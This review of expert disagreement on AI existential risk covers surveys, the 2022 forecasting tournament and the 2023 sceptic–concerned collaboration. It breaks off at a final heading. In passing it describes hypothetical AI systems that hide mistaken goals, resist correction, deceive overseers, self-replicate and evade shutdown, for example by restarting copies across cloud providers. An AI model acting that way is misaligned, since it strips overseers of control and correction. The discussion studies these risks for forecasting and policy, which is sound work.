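# Expert disagreement about AI risk and its effect on policy

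## What experts dispute about AI risk and how dispute can delay policy

Researchers, forecasters and company leaders disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, how likely that is, and how soon it might happen. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, although studies define the term differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of such a catastrophe from AI at about 99%, with Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, who puts it below 1%.

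Governments have to decide on rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) while experts dispute its risks, and some officials and lobbyists have cited the dispute as a reason to wait. The dispute may not be what delays the rules, since the same people often have other reasons to oppose them.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma" for officials. If they act early, they may impose rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

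### The points in dispute

Experts disagree most sharply about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or requires extreme sacrifices. Bengio and colleagues attribute this to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

In a pilot study on the speed of AI progress, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, gave 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI systems would beat human researchers at month-long projects, which suggests that much of their caution came from doubt that systems would get that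 far.

One worry about AI behaviour is that training can give a system goals its developers never intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead. Experts agree that such errors occur, but they dispute whether a far more capable system with a mistaken goal would hide it and resist correction, or whether monitoring would catch the problem first.

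Experts also disagree about how quickly society will adopt AI and adapt to it. Some researchers expect organisations to adopt it fast once they see gains in productivity, while others think institutions will need years to adjust, whatever the technology can do. Rules written for rapid adoption may come too early, and rules that assume slow adoption may be too weak when they are needed.

### Facts, causes and values

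Experts can disagree about what is already true, what causes what, or what is good. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to measure how much of the disagreement about AI risk is of each kind. They analyzed nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, pair optimists with pessimists, and mark where their premises conflicted.

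A pairing on jobs gives an example of factual disagreement. The economist Paul Krugman said that robots were not taking all our jobs; the investor Kai-Fu Lee said that software could already replace routine office work. Labour statistics could settle much of this. (The two claims are in fact nearly compatible, since a job can be replaceable before anyone replaces it, so the coding plainly involves some judgement.)

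LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about what could cause or prevent it. LeCun argues that many groups will build AI at once and that good systems can be used against rogue ones. Yampolskiy answers that this kind of correction cannot work for a disaster that allows no second chance. LeCun also expects superhuman AI to emerge gradually enough for engineers to add safeguards, while Yampolskiy forecasts the opposite.

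The debate over AI companionship is an example of moral disagreement, which Koçak and colleagues call "evaluative". Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a companion-chatbot company, reported that 80% of conversations left users feeling better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest such measurements but objected that human company is worth more. More data on users' moods would not answer that objection.

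Koçak and colleagues used the models to compare 9,182 pairs of opposed arguments about existential risk, and the models classified 82% of the pairs as having contradictory conclusions. The researchers then identified the root disagreements, which did not depend on another disagreement in the same pair. Of these, 40% were about causal claims, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. Although facts made up 39% of the premises in these arguments, the speakers disagreed about relatively few of them.

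These percentages are uncertain, partly because the material comes from one podcast and its host's choice of guests. Two doctoral students checked the models' extraction of the arguments and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, but their check did not cover the later step, in which the models flagged conflicting premises and classified each conflict. The models also filled in unstated premises but may have missed some, and speakers leave values unstated more often than facts.

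If the broad result is right, officials have some reason to wait for more evidence, because evidence can in principle narrow a dispute about causes and forecasts. But waiting settles a forecast only once the event has happened or failed to happen, and nobody can safely test whether humanity would recover from losing control of AI.

### Two surveys of researchers

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that operators can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The two groups did not disagree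 on every question, since 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% also thought those risks were generally overstated.

Survey respondents who knew AI safety terms worried more. Only 21% had a good or fairly good knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research.

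That inference is weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that risks are overstated was 0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in answers. Only roughly 25 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so 15% of that group is about four people. Around ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, who both know the terms and worry about the risks, and most of them were recruited through the fellowship programme that funded the study. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read the literature. Field tested whether reading changes minds by randomly assigning respondents one of four short passages and found no clear effect, although a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for knowing a field.

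*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey from University College London, gives a different impression. In June and July 2024, the researchers invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. When asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Overall, 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

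The 3% figure can understate concern about existential risk, because a researcher who gives extinction a one-in-ten chance may still name misinformation as the top worry, since it is happening now. Another 4% named alignment and control, a category close to existential risk. The sample is also limited. The response rate was 7.6% even counting people who started but did not finish, the questionnaire was only in English, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, although companies build the leading systems. Both surveys also predate much of the progress in AI.

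### Why the percentages do not line up

The AI risk figures gathered in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) measure at least five different things, but people in policy debates cite such figures as though they all measured the same thing.

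| Who answered | Event | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", no deadline | median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction within 100 years | mean 14.4% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| AI researchers, 2023 | an "extremely bad" outcome, supposing that AI outperforms humans at all tasks | 38% of respondents gave at least 10% | *An International Agreement* |
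| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% | *An International Agreement* |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | something goes badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | 10–25% | *An International Agreement* |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | the question in the top row, reworded, with answers in bands | mean 50.5% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |

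Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than existential catastrophe overall. The 2022 forecasting tournament counted a disaster that kills 10% of people as a catastrophe, but it need not be an existential one, because humanity could recover completely. Permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, though it might kill no one. One person could therefore, without contradiction, put the probability at 1% for extinction, 8% for existential catastrophe and 12% for a disaster that kills 10% of people.

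Risk estimates also depend on what respondents are asked to assume. For example, a researcher might think superhuman AI has a 50% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of leading to disaster. That researcher would report a 20% risk if asked to assume that it arrives, and about 10% otherwise.

Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. The 1,321 researchers in the top row answered the same question, yet their mean answer was three times the median, which suggests that a minority gave very high figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports putting the same question to 241 language models, whose answers fell mostly between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than the researchers' answers. Some scholars reject the exercise altogether. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that such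 probabilities mean little because no past data exist to calibrate them, and O'Donovan and colleagues complain that such surveys mask the uncertainty and diversity normal in science.

### Four routes from disagreement to delay

The simplest way dispute can delay policy is by leading officials to wait for better information. An official who cannot tell whether LeCun or Yampolskiy is right may judge that another year of research is worth more than an early rule. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the review by Bengio and colleagues, says that if AI advances extremely fast and systems commonly deceive their overseers, people who wait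 until the danger is clear may not have enough time to prepare.

Opponents of a rule can also cite expert disagreement, which sounds better in a hearing than objecting that the rule would cost them money. This appeal to unsettled science holds that a rule should wait because experts disagree or evidence is lacking. Project Syndicate quotes the American political strategist Frank Luntz advising on global warming that the public's views would change if people came to believe the science was settled. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) identify the same tactic in earlier fights over tobacco and acid rain, and warn that calls for more evidence on AI could serve the same purpose.

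Advocates of regulation may also split over which risks matter most and weaken each other's case. A legislator who hears from one group that extinction matters most, and from another that extinction is a distraction from bias or job losses, may conclude that neither group's bill is ready. Experts' priorities do differ. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked their top three concerns from a list of 24, and only 27% picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks. But differing priorities do not have to produce rival bills, since one law can cover several risks. Of the four routes, this one has the least direct evidence.

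Finally, dispute may raise the standard of proof, leading officials to require more evidence than they would if the claim were uncontested. In an example from Koçak and colleagues, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismisses existential-risk claims as untestable and demands extraordinary proof, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, describes a specific sequence by which a system might escape its operators. They disagree partly about what should count as evidence. *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)*, a study of environmental and technological controversies, explains that because most scientific findings are matters of probability, opponents who can hold regulators to certainty can defeat or postpone most rules, often for decades.

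Casper and colleagues add that a high standard of evidence can be self-defeating. Companies hold much of the relevant evidence and choose what to disclose, so legislators who demand proof of harm before requiring disclosure may never see that proof. This argument applies mainly to process regulation, meaning rules on how developers work, such as reporting and audits. It is weaker for substantive rules on what developers may build or release, where a mistake has worse consequences.

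### The rival explanation

Expert disagreement may have no effect of its own on policy, though all four routes assume it does. Companies have money at stake, officials fear falling behind China, and parties take opposite sides on regulation in general. On this view, those forces would delay rules even if every expert agreed, and the scientific dispute only provides language for arguments people would make anyway. One of Field's respondents, asked what was implausible in a passage about AI, complained instead that the United States was copying European restrictions while enemy nations pulled ahead.

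Casper and colleagues offer some evidence that interests play a role. They report that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not list. A later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. Such ties justify closer scrutiny of an argument, but they do not show that the people making it are insincere. Some of the best-known sceptics are academics with no evident stake in the outcome.

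The two accounts predict different things. If disagreement is the obstacle, rules on the most disputed risks should stall while rules on accepted harms pass, and support should grow as experts converge. Officials who ask for evidence should also change position when they get it. If interests are the obstacle, opposition should depend more on a rule's cost than on the state of the science, and opponents who lose the argument about evidence should switch to another, such as competitiveness. California's AI safety bill SB 1047 could help test these predictions, because the governor called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed it in 2024, and legislators came back with a different bill.

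Laws that pass while experts are still divided would show that agreement is not a precondition for legislation, but disagreement might still have delayed or weakened them. Historical cases in which experts did reach a consensus can show how long regulation took to follow. The cleanest test is an experiment in which randomly chosen legislators are told what share of experts agree, and their support for a rule is compared with that of other legislators. Even that would measure only the effect of the message in the absence of lobbying.

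## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk

Most published figures for AI risk come from people who answered differently worded questions and never had to defend their answers to someone who disagreed. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was meant to avoid both problems. Its organisers gave 169 people the same precisely defined questions, had them argue for months, and paid them for accuracy and good arguments. If experts disagreed about AI mainly because of loose definitions, or because they had not heard the other side's case, the tournament should have brought them closer together.

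The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the 2022 tournament. Two of its leaders, the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, had looked for a systematic survey of existential risks and found none. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says the team spent about six months on definitions alone.

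### Participants and stages

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate, and 15 studied long-run risks in general.

Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a leading threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger recalls three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, so those who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

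The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to consider each other's arguments. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning in writing at every stage, and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), by Matt Clancy.

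Every participant forecast the main risks by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much developers would spend on the largest AI experiment.

### How the organisers paid for accuracy and persuasion

Forecasting tournaments usually score people against what happens. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 70% chance scores 0.09, and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.64. This method can't work for forecasts of extinction by 2100, because nobody can score them for decades, and if extinction happened, no forecaster would be alive to receive a prize.

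For questions beyond 2030, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and they earned more the closer those predictions came. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that if careful people who study the evidence tend to reach similar answers, the best way to predict them is to study the evidence yourself. It acknowledges that participants might instead collude or guess lazily, so the rules have to make those strategies unattractive. Another weakness is that the score tests a participant's own estimate only indirectly, so someone can do well by knowing what the group believes.

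Persuasion had its own rewards. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

### The estimates

The tournament counted AI as causing extinction if it reduced the human population below 5,000, and as causing a catastrophe if more than 10% of people died within five years. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

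| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Death of more than 10% of people | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Death of more than 10% of people | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The AI experts' figure for extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. On extinction from natural causes such as asteroid impacts, the two groups gave almost identical answers, at about 0.004%. This is evidence against the idea that the experts exaggerate every danger in their field or are careless with small numbers. Karger suggests the groups agreed on natural causes because the historical record gives a rough base rate, which AI lacks.

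The groups were also fairly close on when AI would become powerful. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They disagreed far more about how such systems would affect the world. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

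The answers about money may matter more to an official than the probabilities. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an additional $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, and how they would divide the time of 100 extra researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share of each. They therefore agreed that AI risk deserved more attention, even though their estimates of its size differed eightfold. Karger speculates that the groups might also have agreed on some policies, such as legal liability for AI developers, but the tournament did not test this.

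All of these percentages may depend heavily on how the organisers asked for them. In a separate survey, several hundred members of the public gave a median estimate of 2% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. The researchers then showed them the known probabilities of some rare events and asked again, and the median fell to one in 30 million. Some respondents apparently just picked the lowest number available, so the second figure is not much more trustworthy than the first. As of the 2024 interview, nobody had repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities and might change their answers less.

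### How little the groups converged

In private forecasts at the start of the tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, the medians had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. The ratio matters more than the gap in a cost-benefit calculation, which multiplies the probability of a disaster by its cost.

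Even this movement may not have come from persuasion. Karger notes that it is statistically significant only if the forecasts are independent, and people who argue in teams do not make independent forecasts. News during those months may also have reassured the experts. For the tournament as a whole, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

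Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as probability theory prescribes. A well-informed person's disagreement is some evidence that you are wrong, so both sides should have revised their forecasts. The researchers think it more likely that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions about the distant future, where they would not soon be proven wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

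The first of those findings also has a more innocent explanation. Karger points out that the start of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line. Someone who expects AI progress to accelerate sharply in the 2040s could agree with a sceptic about 2024 and disagree completely about 2100.

Another possible reason is that the debate was not very good. Participants argued in writing on an online platform, and no one required them to meet or guided them towards the source of a disagreement. Karger describes experts who cited the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that this was one man's opinion, after which the exchange made no further progress. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the arguments by the time they came. Another doubted that such complex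 topics could be debated in comment threads at all.

These complaints probably partly explain why participants' forecasts did not converge, though even the most active participants barely changed theirs. In response to the criticism, the organisers ran a smaller and more closely guided collaboration in 2023.

### The 2025 accuracy study

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and in September of that year the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of how well participants had done. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

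| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The observed score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The observed score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The observed score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
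| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' errors were smaller than the superforecasters' on all four questions, which is evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better. But the four results were not independent, because they all came from language models improving faster than people expected. A forecaster who didn't foresee that would have been wrong on every question. The evidence is therefore closer to that of a single question, where the result was between two and four times likelier on the experts' forecasts than on the superforecasters'. Only if the questions were independent could one multiply the ratios between the two columns, which would give about 65.

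The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters.

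Across all subjects, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not beat extending the trend.

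### Whether a track record shows whom to believe

An official who can't judge the technical arguments might reasonably hope to judge the forecasters instead, by waiting a few years to see who had forecast AI and other subjects well and then giving more weight to their views on extinction. The choice of whom to believe matters. When Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to study whether faster science does more good than harm, the results depended heavily on which group's forecasts were used.

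In its accuracy study, the institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. Accurate forecasters were about as likely to be worried as inaccurate ones. An official who had delayed a decision in 2022 to see these scores would have waited three years and learned little about whose risk estimate to trust.

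The test was too weak, however, to show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run risk. With 30 people, about the number of AI experts, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from -0.36 to 0.36. With all 169 participants, that range would narrow to about -0.15 to 0.15, but each person's accuracy score would still rest on at most 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI. Luck strongly affects such a score, which would hide part of any real relationship.

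Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which is why assuming no change did so well. People who predict continuity score well on such questions, whether they do so from good judgement or from habit. But the dispute about AI is largely about whether there will be a sharp break with the past, and a forecaster who always predicts continuity will score well until such a break happens.

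The organisers also compared the third of participants most concerned about AI with the third least concerned, and found that their median predictions were similar on most short-run questions. The outcomes could therefore show little about which group had better judgment. Karger expected this a year before the study appeared, saying it was "completely wishful thinking" to suppose that two years of results would settle who was right.

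Hadshar reports that participants with the best reciprocal scores, which measured how well they predicted other people's forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of risk, and that the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. But that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, so their better scores may reflect familiarity more than foresight.

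### The questions that resolve in 2030

The next large group of questions will be resolved in 2030. Those on AI include the date of the first publicly known advanced system, US spending on computer research and development, the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services, and labour force participation in OECD countries. Others concern global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, carbon capture, the share of electricity from solar and wind, deaths from nuclear weapons, and international health emergencies. The institute will then be able to check whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views on existential risk from people who forecast less well. It has also started a standing panel of experts, whose AI forecasts it can score more often.

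The questions about catastrophe itself will probably provide little evidence about which group forecasts better. The AI experts gave a 99.65% chance that AI would not kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 99.99%. If 2030 passes without such a disaster, an observer should barely change their mind about either group, because both considered that outcome almost certain.

The groups are further apart on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, it would be strong evidence that the experts are better judges of AI progress, but much of the dispute about danger would remain. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives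 by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for human extinction by 2100 to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs to 6%.

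## The 2023 adversarial collaboration between sceptics and the concerned

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with a smaller adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree look for what would settle or explain their dispute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that 22 people worked on it for eight weeks, and that the two sides' median estimates still differed by a factor of about 170 at the end.

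The organisers wanted to test four explanations for the dispute. The two sides might not understand each other's arguments. They might also disagree about what will happen by 2030, about what will happen over a much longer period, or about how to reason about the future in general, not only about AI.

### Recruitment and design

The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. They had also stood out for their written reasoning and cooperative manner. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of AI safety research and paid for this project, recommended the first candidates, and the organisers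 then searched more widely.

The organisers deliberately picked participants from the two ends of the range of opinion, so the size of the gap between them does not show how divided experts are in general. The project is more useful as a study of why a large disagreement persists.

Participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a one-hour video call with someone from the other side. On the calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view on the main dispute. The organisers moderated about 35 of these calls.

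The sceptics did extra work. They read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI could make this century the most important in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with AI risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

It is reasonable to be suspicious of the role of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Its staff recommended participants and some of the sceptics' reading, and under the rules a panel of its researchers would judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe. But a bias towards concern should have raised the sceptics' estimates, and they hardly changed. The funder may have had more influence on the choice of questions.

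### How far the forecasts moved

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' small rise is doubtful, because their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another raised a forecast solely to correct a typo.

Six people on the concerned side lowered their estimates and nobody raised one, but only one of the six cited something that might have come from debate, a better understanding of how often other species survived the arrival of humans. Three credited the reaction of governments and the public to AI in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, including one who had gone from 60% to 30%. Another moved some probability to an AI "takeover" that would not meet the project's definition of catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason.

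These participants became less worried because they expected governments to act. If officials cited the lower estimates as a reason not to act, they would remove the reason the estimates fell.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields seem to change minds somewhat more often. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 of them. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. All 29 had completed their projects, so the sample leaves out collaborations that broke down. Scholars in such projects can also run an experiment together, whereas nobody in 2023 could run one on the state of the world in 2100.

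### Whether the two sides understood each other

In a survey at the end, participants listed the three best arguments for each side. The concerned participants' list of sceptical arguments closely matched the sceptics' own. Both lists included the points that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing every human is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics described the concerned participants' arguments equally well, listing the points that AI was advancing faster than expected, that nobody knew how to make advanced systems reliably pursue the intended goals, and that competition discouraged developers from being careful.

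Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the researchers judged the similarity of the lists themselves and did not ask participants whether the other side had understood them. Some participants volunteered that it had not. Three of the concerned were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned. People can also repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Still, after 80 hours of work, a lack of exposure to the arguments no longer plausibly explains most of the sceptics' doubt.

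### How the researchers scored a crux

If the two sides disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030, events up to 2030 should bring them closer together. The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes each on the 33 most promising, and about an hour each on four questions that the organisers defined more carefully.

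The researchers scored each crux by its value of information, meaning how much a person can expect the answer to change their belief. A shocking event may score low if it is very unlikely, as may a likely event that would change nobody's mind.

The report gives an example of a typical participant's best crux. A concerned participant starts with a 25% risk of catastrophe and thinks there is a 20% chance that some event will happen by 2030. If it happens, the participant's estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it does not, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighting each result by its probability gives the original figure:

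0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

The results have to average out in this way because someone who expected the news to raise their estimate on balance would have good reason to raise it already.

The sceptic in the example starts at 1% and has a different crux, also with a 20% chance of happening. It would raise the estimate to 3.37% if it happened and lower it to 0.41% if it did not:

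0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41% = 0.67% + 0.33% = 1%

The average doesn't change in either case, so the score has to measure how far the possible answers lie from it. In percentage points, the concerned participant can expect to move by about 7.5 points and the sceptic by just under 1. But measuring in percentage points makes it nearly impossible for a sceptic to have a good crux. The researchers therefore used a logarithmic scale, because they thought a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

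Their figures match a standard formula for the uncertainty, or entropy, of a yes-or-no question:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of "yes". The formula gives zero when a person is certain either way. With base-10 logarithms, the concerned participant starts with an uncertainty of 0.244 and can expect learning the answer to reduce it to 0.232, or by about 5%. The sceptic can expect a reduction from 0.0243 to 0.0221, or about 9%. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would reduce the uncertainty by 100%. So even the best tested crux for a given person would typically leave more than nine-tenths of their uncertainty.

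Part of this is unavoidable for people with very low estimates. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%.

### The best shared crux

The question most likely to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar project would find, by the end of 2030, that leading models can devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

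There were 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, and this was the best crux for 49 of them. The next best, whether an AI would write and release improved AI software without being asked, came top for only seven. The researchers illustrate the effect with the pair in the middle of the ranking, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
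|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake and Yael would move further apart if evaluators found the abilities, and closer together if evaluators did not, because Yael would then become less worried. The researchers combined the two people's forecasts into a 22% chance that evaluators would find the abilities. On that basis, they expect the gap to shrink by 1.2 points, to 21.5. The 1.2-point reduction depends on their logarithmic scale, and a simple weighted average of the two gaps gives a reduction of about 1.0.

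The expected convergence may be less than one point. If Yael is right that a positive finding has a 31.5% chance, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as at the start. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap is 20.9 points. Any expected convergence therefore depends on giving some weight to Blake's view that these abilities are less likely to appear.

The prospects for agreement look better when the gap is measured as a ratio. If evaluators found the abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%. The two estimates would then differ by a factor of 25, down from 250 at the start. The median sceptic gave evaluators only a 1% chance of finding the abilities, so this outcome adds very little to an average. But the tenfold rise suggests that a demonstration could move sceptics in a way that eight weeks of argument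 did not.

The question remains open until 31 December 2030. A positive finding could settle it sooner, but a negative answer, which would bring Blake's and Yael's views together, can come only at the end of the period. Officials who wanted this evidence before acting might have to wait until 2031.

People may disagree about what the answer means when it comes. A system that rents space from several cloud companies and starts a new copy whenever one is deleted could count as avoiding shutdown, but a stricter evaluator might require it to break into secure computing centres, which is much harder. The concerned participants also disagreed about whether a positive finding would be bad news. Some thought it would mean danger was arriving sooner, while others would be reassured that the evaluators had caught it.

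### Whom each side would believe

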